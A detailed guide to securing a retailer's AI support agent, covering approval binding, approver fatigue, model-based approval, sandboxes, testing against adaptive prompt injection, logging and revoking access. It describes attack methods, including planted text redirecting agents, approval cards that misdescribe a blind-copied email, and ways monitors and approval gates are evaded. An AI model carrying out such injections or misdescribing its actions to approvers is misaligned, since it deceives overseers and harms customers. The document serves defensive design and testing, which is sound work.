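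Isolation doesn't make a script's output safe to share. Anthropic's build pipeline, for example, leaked secrets in the output it published. A script's output should carry the combined labels of the files the script read, and the firewall should check those labels before the agent puts the output in an email, a public comment or a shared log.

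## Asking a person to approve an action

An employee must approve refunds between $50 and $500, changes to contact details, and any email from the agent before the retailer's firewall lets the calls through. Software can ensure that the call that runs is the one she approved, but it can't make her read the request carefully, so the retailer also has to keep the number of requests low.

### What an approval has to bind

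An approval binds a detail if the software refuses to carry out the action once that detail changes. The table shows which details the retailer should bind for an example refund of $180.

| Detail | In this refund | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | Refund 18000 cents on payment P-1207 | Someone raises the amount after the employee agrees |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the order | The money goes to another account |
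| State of the record | No refund or replacement so far | A colleague sends a replacement, and the customer gets both |
| Requester | The support agent, in employee 17's session | Another agent or session uses the approval |
| Approver | Employee 17, who may refund up to $500 | A trainee approves a refund she couldn't issue herself |
| Expiry and uses | 30 minutes, once | The agent repeats the refund next week |

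Published designs differ in what they tie an approval to. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) ties it to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) adds the recipient, the purpose and the approver's authority. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the state of the record. In its example, an application approves marking an invoice as paid, and the company then blocks the vendor. The approval should no longer count, even though the call is the same.

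The retailer can bind the approval to the few fields that affect the decision, such as the order's status and the amount already refunded. It shouldn't bind the approval to the whole customer record, because a colleague's edit to a delivery note would then cancel a refund.

To detect changes, the firewall writes the complete request in a standard form and computes its hash, H(request). A later version may run only if

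H(later request) = H(approved request)

For *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built a gateway called ASU that runs only its own stored copy of the approved request. Silverlock recommends a similar approach.

### A $180 refund from hold to execution

Suppose a customer writes that a $180 coat arrived torn.

1. At 10:00 the agent issues the refund call, and the firewall holds it because the amount is above $50.
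2. The firewall looks up which card will receive the money, stores the complete request and sets a deadline of 10:30. It tells the agent that the request is pending. The agent can draft the reply in the meantime, since a held call need not block the rest of the session, as *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) points out.
3. The firewall builds an approval card from the stored request and shows it to the employee on a page the agent can't write to. The card lists the amount, order, recipient and any earlier refunds.
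4. At 10:12 the employee approves. The firewall checks that she may approve refunds of this size and records her decision with the hash.
5. The firewall reads the order again. If a colleague has sent a replacement since 10:00, it cancels the approval.
6. The firewall marks the approval as used, gets a new token because the ten-minute one has expired, and sends the stored request to the payments server.

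If nobody answers by 10:30, the firewall blocks the refund, and clicking "approve" at 10:31 has no effect. Approving unanswered requests by default would let an attacker succeed by sending them when nobody is at work. After the deadline passes, the agent can tell the employee that the refund still needs a decision, but a new attempt needs a new approval.

A different timeout can occur after step 6, if the payments server doesn't reply. The customer may or may not have received the money, so the firewall should look up the refund before anyone tries again. The approval stays used in either case. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, a failed tool call also uses up its one-use permit. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), repeating a request for a confirmed action returns the existing record without creating a new permission.

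### When the approved request isn't what runs

Many software kits for building agents let a person approve an action, but they often don't tie the approval closely enough to that one action. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten kits and could test this tie in eight approval mechanisms. In four, someone could make the agent run something other than what was approved. With LangGraph and Agno, anyone who could resume the paused agent could replace the arguments and send a bare "approve". In five, restoring an earlier saved state let one approval run an action twice. Developers can close several of these gaps themselves, for example by giving each approval a unique number and letting only a trusted service resume the agent.

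Even when the arguments stay the same, the employee can be shown a description that doesn't match them. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asks an agent to email a report to his boss. The agent also blind-copies an outsider, but its description mentions only the email to the boss. The researchers gave this case to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the action when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown a card that the gateway had built from the actual call.

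Across 23 attacks, the card raised the models' refusal rate from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%. The study had no human approvers, and a busy employee may read a card less closely than a model does.

The card may not help an approver who relies on the agent's own explanation. With a simulated approver of this kind, attacks succeeded 54% of the time whether or not the trusted card accompanied the explanation. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The retailer should therefore leave the agent's explanation off the card. The card shouldn't use a tool server's wording either. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question, and the software kit that Kodathala and colleagues tested passed the server's text along unchanged. Payments of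 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical questions.

Even when the action that runs exactly matches the one a person approved, it can have side effects they didn't approve. Wang describes a developer who approves a command to save certain code changes in a project where a script automatically adds other changed files. The command that runs is the one she approved, but it saves more than she intended. The retailer would have the same problem if changing a customer's email address triggered an automatic message to the new address.

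Zhang and colleagues address this for databases. Their software makes the change provisionally, compares everything that changed with what the application approved, and reverses it all if it finds anything extra. In tests on twelve business tasks, it rejected the wrong outcome in all 39 combinations of task and fault and allowed every correct run. The method can't undo a message or payment that has already been sent.

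### How many requests an employee can read

Suppose the support agent handles 200 tickets a day and makes 12 tool calls for each, or 2,400 calls in total. An employee who had to approve every call and spent ten seconds on each would need about 6.7 hours a day. Ten seconds is also too short to check a refund against an order. If the firewall holds only 3% of calls for approval, she gets 72 requests and can spend a minute on each, which takes 72 minutes.

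The retailer's tiers alone don't reduce approvals to 3% of calls. Every reply to a customer is in tier 2, and the 200 replies already make up 8.3% of calls. The retailer can reduce this by approving fixed wording once for routine answers, such as where a parcel is, and having software fill in the details and the address from its records. If fixed replies cover 150 tickets, the other 50 replies still need approval. Together with 22 refunds and changes to contact details, that makes 72 approvals, or about 3% of calls.

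### What people do when software asks them

Most published evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

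An experiment in the 2026 article gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative when it published the results. An employee who is responsible for the shop's money may do better. The drop over a session still matters for the retailer, because one employee who reviewed all 72 requests in one sitting would go past 50 requests. Splitting them evenly between two employees would give each 36.

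Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that refusing legitimate actions can have the same effect.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent. The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically, and users granted more autonomy as they gained experience. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5% at first, according to the study's text as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Some of the move toward automatic approval may just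 be people changing a default setting they never liked. Watching and interrupting suits coding, where a user can often undo a bad edit, but it comes too late for a refund that has gone out.

An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by making the agent send many requests. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven mechanisms for a limit on requests within a run, and none had one. Their own gateway allows one open request per session and three per user, and locks out a requester after three refusals. In simulations, these limits reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60%. Those rates depend on how often the researchers assumed a person would miss something, but they suggest that limits alone don't solve the problem.

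### A second model as the approver

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a model that judges each action. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and from version 2.1.283 new interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Some actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, run without the model's review. The rest go through a fast first check, and the model reasons at length only about actions flagged as suspicious. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's explanations therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly.

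| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions it missed | Safe actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real calls by Anthropic's employees | Not measured | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% of 52 | Not measured |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 31.9% of those the model judged |

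The last row comes from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks left unclear which systems the agent could change, or how much. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which the model never checked. The model missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did check. These tasks were much harder than ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which is based on only 52 cases.

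Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Similarly, a request to "sort out" a complaint at the retailer leaves it unclear whether to refund $20 or $400.

The model still blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 that the model allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. An inattentive person adds almost nothing to a good automatic check.

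Other favourable results are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without the checks, however, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

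A model approving a support agent's refunds would also need to judge whether the retailer owes the money, which depends on the order and the payment, but auto mode's model doesn't see tool results. The firewall could give an approving model those facts from the retailer's own records while still withholding the customer's letter. Such a model is best used to refuse or flag held requests before an employee sees them, and it shouldn't be able to approve a tier 2 action alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

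### Sandboxing so that fewer actions need approval

A sandbox reduces approval requests by limiting what an action can damage. Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands change files only in the working directory and connect only to approved servers, and asks the user when a command needs more access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

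The sandbox still lets a command damage files it is allowed to change or leak data through a permitted connection. It also doesn't restrict connectors, because MCP servers run outside the sandbox for shell commands unless the user isolates the whole program, according to Anthropic's documentation. Even an isolated payments server has to contact the payment processor to issue a refund, so isolation alone wouldn't prevent an unwanted one.

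A sandbox can also give an approver better evidence of what a command does. The text of `make clean`, for example, doesn't show whether it will delete temporary files or source code, and the effect might differ between projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without network access. A model reads a short report of the effects, and Caper then either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state.

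The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, and on harmless versions of the same tasks. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode, which the researchers ran with the same judging model. Caper's model blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless versions when it had the report of effects, and in 61.8% when it didn't. A tool could detect the sandbox, behave well there and do harm later, but the tests included no such tool.

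| | Person | Second model | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | A few unusual requests that depend on knowledge outside the records | Thousands of routine calls, with no fatigue late in the day | Scripts and file changes that software can discard |
| Main failure | Approves out of habit | Mistakes a vague request for consent | Cannot undo effects that leave it |
| Use for the support agent | Refunds above $50, changes to contact details and replies without fixed wording | Flagging suspicious requests before an employee sees them | Scripts, such as one that adds up refunds |

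### Drafts and batches

For replies without fixed wording, the agent can write a draft and leave the sending to an employee, so it doesn't need the mail provider's sending scope. The employee can also correct the text, which she can't do with a yes-or-no request. The retailer should stop the agent from editing the draft once she opens it. Otherwise, she may send a sentence she never saw.

An employee still has to read the drafts before sending them. At a minute each, 50 drafts take 50 minutes, and she can send a draft as thoughtlessly as she clicks "approve".

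Batch approval lets an employee decide on several held calls together. It works best for calls from the same ticket. If one card shows a $180 refund beside a change of email address, the employee can see that both came from the same letter and ask whether the real customer wrote it. Approving 20 unrelated refunds as a batch is quicker, but the employee can easily miss a bad one. The approval's hash should cover the whole list so that nobody can add a call afterwards.

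A standing approval also covers calls the agent hasn't made yet. In ASU, a user can tick a box to allow similar actions. The recipient stays fixed, and only a capped amount or a limited length of text may vary. The permission has an expiry, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attack that tried to stretch such a permission to a new recipient. Offering the box reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver usually read the card, because the gateway refused the new recipient. With a careless approver, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one thoughtless click also authorised later actions.

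The retailer's standing approval for fixed replies lets the agent choose only which reply to use. Software writes the text and takes the address from the customer's record. A standing approval for refunds to any customer would be much riskier.

### Two approvers for the gravest actions

The retailer's firewall blocks the agent from deleting customer records. If customers start asking for deletion often enough that the retailer wants the agent to prepare those requests, the retailer could move deletion to tier 2 and require two approvers, as UT Austin's scheme does for irreversible actions.

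Both employees should see the same stored request, and the firewall should check that they are different people with the authority to approve it. Neither should be the employee who gave the agent the task, since she already expects the deletion to be right. Each should decide without seeing the other's answer, and the firewall should delete nothing unless both approve before the deadline.

Two approvers are most useful when one of them is dishonest or a thief has taken over her account. They help less with inattention. If each missed 86.4% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 75%:

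0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 0.75

If careful review reduced each person's misses to 20% and those misses were independent, both would miss only 4%. They are rarely independent, because two colleagues can fall for the same forged letter, or each can assume the other has checked it. The retailer should therefore give them different checks to make. One could confirm the request with the customer using the contact details already on her record, while the other checks that the agent selected the right record and that no open order still needs it.

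## Testing, monitoring and withdrawing access

The retailer's limits depend on settings that someone can get wrong, so it should test the limits before the agent handles real mail, and again whenever the model, the policy or a tool server changes. For these tests, it needs a copy of the system with invented customers and a payment account that moves no real money.

### An acceptance test in order

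The first five tests exercise ordinary software. The agent comes last, because a fault in the firewall would make its results hard to interpret.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call every forbidden action from a script, without the model | A refusal, and a log entry naming the rule | The limit existed only in the prompt or the tool list |
| 2. Try values on either side of every limit | The decision changes exactly at the limit | A wrong comparison, a wrong unit or a total that resets |
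| 3. Reuse an old approval | A refusal, and only one action in the service's own records | The approval covers more than one request or one use |
| 4. Change a tool's definition | The action moves to tier 3 until somebody reviews it | The firewall accepts whatever the server currently lists |
| 5. Stop the policy service | The firewall refuses every call, and employees can still work by hand | Calls go through when nothing can check them |
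| 6. Run the agent on normal tasks and on planted text | The agent finishes most normal tasks, and planted text causes no harmful action | The rules are too strict, or they permit a harmful sequence of calls |

The script uses the agent's own credential to call the tools directly, requesting an export, a deletion, an email to a stranger and another customer's record, all of which should be refused. If the tester asked the agent to make these requests, the model might decline before the firewall's check could run. The script should also make one permitted call, such as looking up a test customer's payment. If that fails too, the token has probably expired, and the other refusals are not evidence that the rules work.

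**Limits.** Besides the refund thresholds, the tester has to check limits on running totals. Two $30 refunds to the same customer, sent at the same moment, come to more than $50, so one should go through and the other should wait for an employee. If both go through, the payments server is reading the total and updating it in separate steps. The tester also has to check a 30-minute approval deadline at 29 and 31 minutes.

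**Old approvals.** After an approved $180 refund runs, the tester sends the same request again, then changes the amount, then tries it from another session. The payments server refuses a second refund of the same charge anyway, so its refusal doesn't show whether the firewall marked the approval as used. An approved email is a better test, because a mail provider will usually send the same message twice. The NSA notes that MCP does not itself guarantee that repeated calls are harmless.

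To test whether the firewall detects changes to tool definitions, the tester changes one word of a description on a test server, then adds an optional argument, then adds a new tool. The tester should time how long the firewall takes to detect each change, since it may be working from a stored tool list. The tester should also make the mail server copy every message to an outsider without changing its tool definitions, as `postmark-mcp` did. The firewall will miss this, and the test shows whether the network boundary catches it.

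A firewall may correctly refuse calls when the policy service is off but let them through when the service takes 30 seconds to answer, so the tester should try both. Calls that failed during the outage should not run automatically once the service returns, because an employee may have already done the work by hand, for example by issuing a refund.

To test the agent, the tester plants text everywhere an outsider can write, including subject lines, delivery notes and the courier's tracking page. As in AgentDojo, ordinary code then checks the test mailbox and payment account for harm.

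The retailer should run the same attacks with the firewall off. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a standard set of attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence added to that agent would have appeared to work.

If the model resists nearly all planted instructions, the tester can replace it with a simple program that follows every one, as Iyer and Babu did. Any harm that program does is harm the firewall would permit if an attacker took control of the model.

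### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

A fixed test set contains attacks written by someone who had not yet seen the defence under test. A defence can score well by recognising their wording, but a real attacker can use different wording. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries a message, looks at the outcome, revises the message and tries again.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences this way, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers out of a model. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

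One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of its task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks rarely got past it, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one successful attack, the planted text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task.

Human participants collectively succeeded in attacking every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

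The twelve defences all try to make a model resist or recognise bad text, and Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets. The results therefore don't measure how well a refund limit holds.

Newer tests have repeated the finding with less powerful attackers. Ma and colleagues let a model revise each attack only six times, and told it only how often each version had worked. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, let 28.0% of the revised attacks through. Progent, which limits tool calls, let 7.7% through. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed attacks.

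Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. Without a defence, fixed attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to something the agent would read, such as a to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. The retailer's tests should therefore include vague requests such as "do whatever this customer wants" if employees write them.

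#### How much the attacker's strength matters

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 copies of a model work together to attack another model. The copies shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 invented scenarios, they tried to trigger one tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attackers try to make the agent record a set of vital signs.

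The table shows how Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the study, did against different attackers.

| Attacking model | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

Testing with only the weaker attackers would have produced a perfect score for a model that a stronger attacker could redirect in a third of the scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so the figures don't describe the finished product. The attackers' goals were also mostly harmless, and a model might resist harmful requests more firmly.

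The retailer has reason to repeat its tests when it changes models, because resistance differed between models in the same study. With the full 320 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in only 10% of scenarios, and the three open-weight models in 1% each.

An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacking program doesn't work. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, describes an attacker that learns from its successful attacks. In most configurations it had no successes, and the paper does not count those runs as evidence of robustness. The retailer should first confirm that its attacking program can beat the agent with the firewall off.

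For a system of this size, the retailer could pick a few harmful goals, such as an undeserved refund or a record sent to a stranger, and have a model revise each attack 50 times. An employee who knows the rules should also spend an afternoon trying to get around them. The retailer should record the number of attempts and who made them, because "no successes" means little without that information.

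### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer runs 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has the same chance p of succeeding and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. At that rate, if the retailer received two malicious letters a day, one attack would succeed about every 50 days.

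If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. That limit is about 3% after 100 trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

When a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thorough the trial's methods for detecting harm were. Similarly, a test of a support agent that looks only for wrong refunds would miss a phone number hidden in a web address.

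The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the retailer runs 10 different messages 30 times each, the 300 results may not be independent. In the worst case, every run of a message gives the same outcome, so the effective sample size is 10 and the true rate across possible messages could be as high as 26%.

The assumption fails completely against an adaptive attacker, who builds each attempt on the earlier ones and keeps whatever works. The 1% figure applies only to attacks like those in the test and isn't a limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

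Tests that call the firewall directly don't need these statistics, because if the policy refuses a $900 refund once, it will refuse the same request again until somebody changes the rules or the data they use.

### What the log should contain

A test shows how the system behaved on one day. After that, the retailer depends on its log, and the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep none or record only minimal details. A useful entry shows who asked for what, which rules applied and what happened. This one, with invented values, records the approved $180 refund for the torn coat:

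```json
{"time": "2026-10-07T10:12:41Z",
 "case": "T-4471",
 "agent": "support-agent",
 "user": "employee-17",
 "action": "payments/refund",
 "arguments": {"payment_id": "P-1207", "amount_cents": 18000},
 "policy_version": "2026-10-02.1",
 "decision": "allowed after approval",
 "approver": "employee-17",
 "result": "refunded",
 "token": "[removed]"}
```

The policy version lets an investigator find the exact rules behind a decision, even if they have since changed. The case number links this refund to the letter the agent read beforehand. The firewall should log the decision before it sends the call and add the result afterwards, so that an entry without a result marks a call whose outcome is unknown.

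The NSA recommends recording the exact parameters of every call and, where feasible, a hash of its result. Recording exact parameters would fill the log with customers' letters, which anyone with access to the log could read. The retailer can instead log amounts, record numbers and recipients, and store message texts separately, where fewer people have access.

Software should remove passwords, keys and tokens before it writes a log entry. Replacing a short value such as a phone number with an ordinary hash is unsafe, because somebody could hash every possible number and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also requires a secret, prevents this as long as the secret stays out of the log.

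The agent's credentials must not let it change or delete log entries. Each day, the retailer should also compare the log with the payment processor's list of refunds. If a refund appears only on the processor's list, either an employee issued it manually or it reached the processor by a route that bypasses the firewall.

### Signals that deserve an alert

The NSA suggests looking for repeated or malformed requests, failed authorisations and unexpected tool calls. The retailer might start with these when monitoring the support agent.

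| Signal | Possible causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Several refusals in one case | Planted text, or a rule that blocks honest work | Pause the case and read the customer's letter |
| The same refusal in many cases | An organised attack, or a faulty update | Check what changed just before the refusals began |
| A destination that no earlier call used | A leak, or a new supplier | Hold the call until the connector's owner confirms it |
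| A rising approval rate, or approvals within a few seconds | Tired approvers, or better requests from the agent | Have a second employee review a sample |
| A refund with no log entry and no employee's name | A route around the firewall | Revoke the credential that made it |
| No entries at all during working hours | A logging fault, or calls taking another route | Stop the agent until logging works again |

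A rising approval rate is the hardest of these to interpret, because it could mean that employees are checking requests less carefully or that the agent is making fewer bad ones. The retailer can test whether employees are still checking by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse, much as Anthropic's research vendor did with its testers. The firewall must discard the test request even if an employee approves it.

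The thresholds need to fit normal traffic. Suppose 5% of the retailer's 200 daily cases include one harmless refusal. An alert for every refusal would produce at least ten false alarms a day, and employees would soon ignore the alerts. Requiring three refusals in one case would remove most of these false alarms, but would miss an attacker who succeeds on the second try.

Monitoring can detect a harmful action too late to stop it. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes the AI Risk Quadrant, an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents. The assessment rated 37% as good at logging but poor at preventing or limiting harm, and judged that another 38% could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring was likely to respond. These figures are the assessors' ratings, not counts of incidents, and most of the defences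 that vendors claimed had no independent verification.

Where possible, the firewall should therefore hold the next call as soon as a signal appears, before anyone reads the alert. Pausing only the affected case is usually enough. If a single suspicious letter could shut down the whole agent, anyone could stop the retailer's customer service by sending one.

### Agents that nobody uses

Access also needs an end date. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports on a 2026 study in which Arrakis Security examined agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks.

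| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Enabled agents that had not run in 60 days | About 76% |
| Agents that had not run in 180 days | 44% |
| Dormant agents that an outsider could still start through an unsigned webhook | About a quarter |
| Agents with keys or tokens that never expired, stored in their configuration | 19% |

A webhook is a web address that starts a program when another system sends it a message. If the message isn't signed, the agent can't verify who sent it, and in some cases anyone who knows the address can start the agent. The agent then runs with whatever access it had when people last used it.

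The article describes the sample only as "thousands" of agents. Arrakis gains business when companies worry about forgotten agents, and its customers may not be typical. Some agents run only once a quarter, so a gap of 60 days doesn't prove nobody needs them. The 180-day figure is more convincing because a quarterly agent would have run at least once in that time.

Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says unused agents remain because in most companies nobody is responsible for removing them. The retailer should therefore name an owner and a deputy for each agent and connector, and set a date on which access ends unless the owner renews it. Ninety days would be a reasonable initial period. If the owner leaves the company, the deputy should take over or the access should end.

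The owner should renew the agent's permission for each action separately. For example, if the log has no record of the agent changing a customer's contact details since the last renewal, the owner can remove that permission and keep the rest.

### Revoking access and timing it

Closing the page where employees talk to the agent leaves its credentials working. To withdraw access completely, the retailer has to do the following.

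1. Block the agent's identity at the gateway, which stops new calls by that route.
2. Disable webhooks, schedules and anything else that can start the agent.
3. Stop the broker from issuing tokens, and revoke any refresh tokens.
4. Cancel pending requests, unused approvals and standing approvals.
5. Revoke the credentials that tool servers hold for outside services, such as the mail server's token for the whole mailbox.

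Revoking the mail server's token would also cut off any other agent that depends on it, which is a good reason to give each agent separate credentials.

An access token may keep working after it has been revoked, because many servers check only its signature and expiry time, not its status with the authorization server. If tokens expire after ten minutes, the delay is short. For refunds, the payments server could check each token's status with the authorization server before paying, which adds a query to each call but removes the delay.

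A timed drill shows how long it takes to withdraw an agent's access. A script uses the agent's credentials to look up a test payment every five seconds, both through the gateway and directly at the payments server. A manager then tells whoever is on duty to stop the agent.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The manager gives the order |
| 14:04 | The gateway starts refusing the agent's calls |
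| 14:05 | The script gets one more token from the broker |
| 14:06 | The broker stops issuing tokens |
| 14:15 | The last token expires, and the payments server refuses direct calls |

Judging by the gateway's log, withdrawal would seem to have taken four minutes, but a thief with that last token could have used it for fifteen. Someone who didn't write the procedure should be on duty, because the drill also has to show whether the instructions are clear and whether that person has the rights to carry them out. The retailer may discover, for example, that the only employee who can revoke the mail provider's token is on holiday.

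When the retailer restores access, it should issue new credentials and repeat the direct calls from the acceptance test. Someone in a hurry may have reconnected the agent with an employee's token. The agent would still answer customers normally, but it would also have permission to export the whole table.
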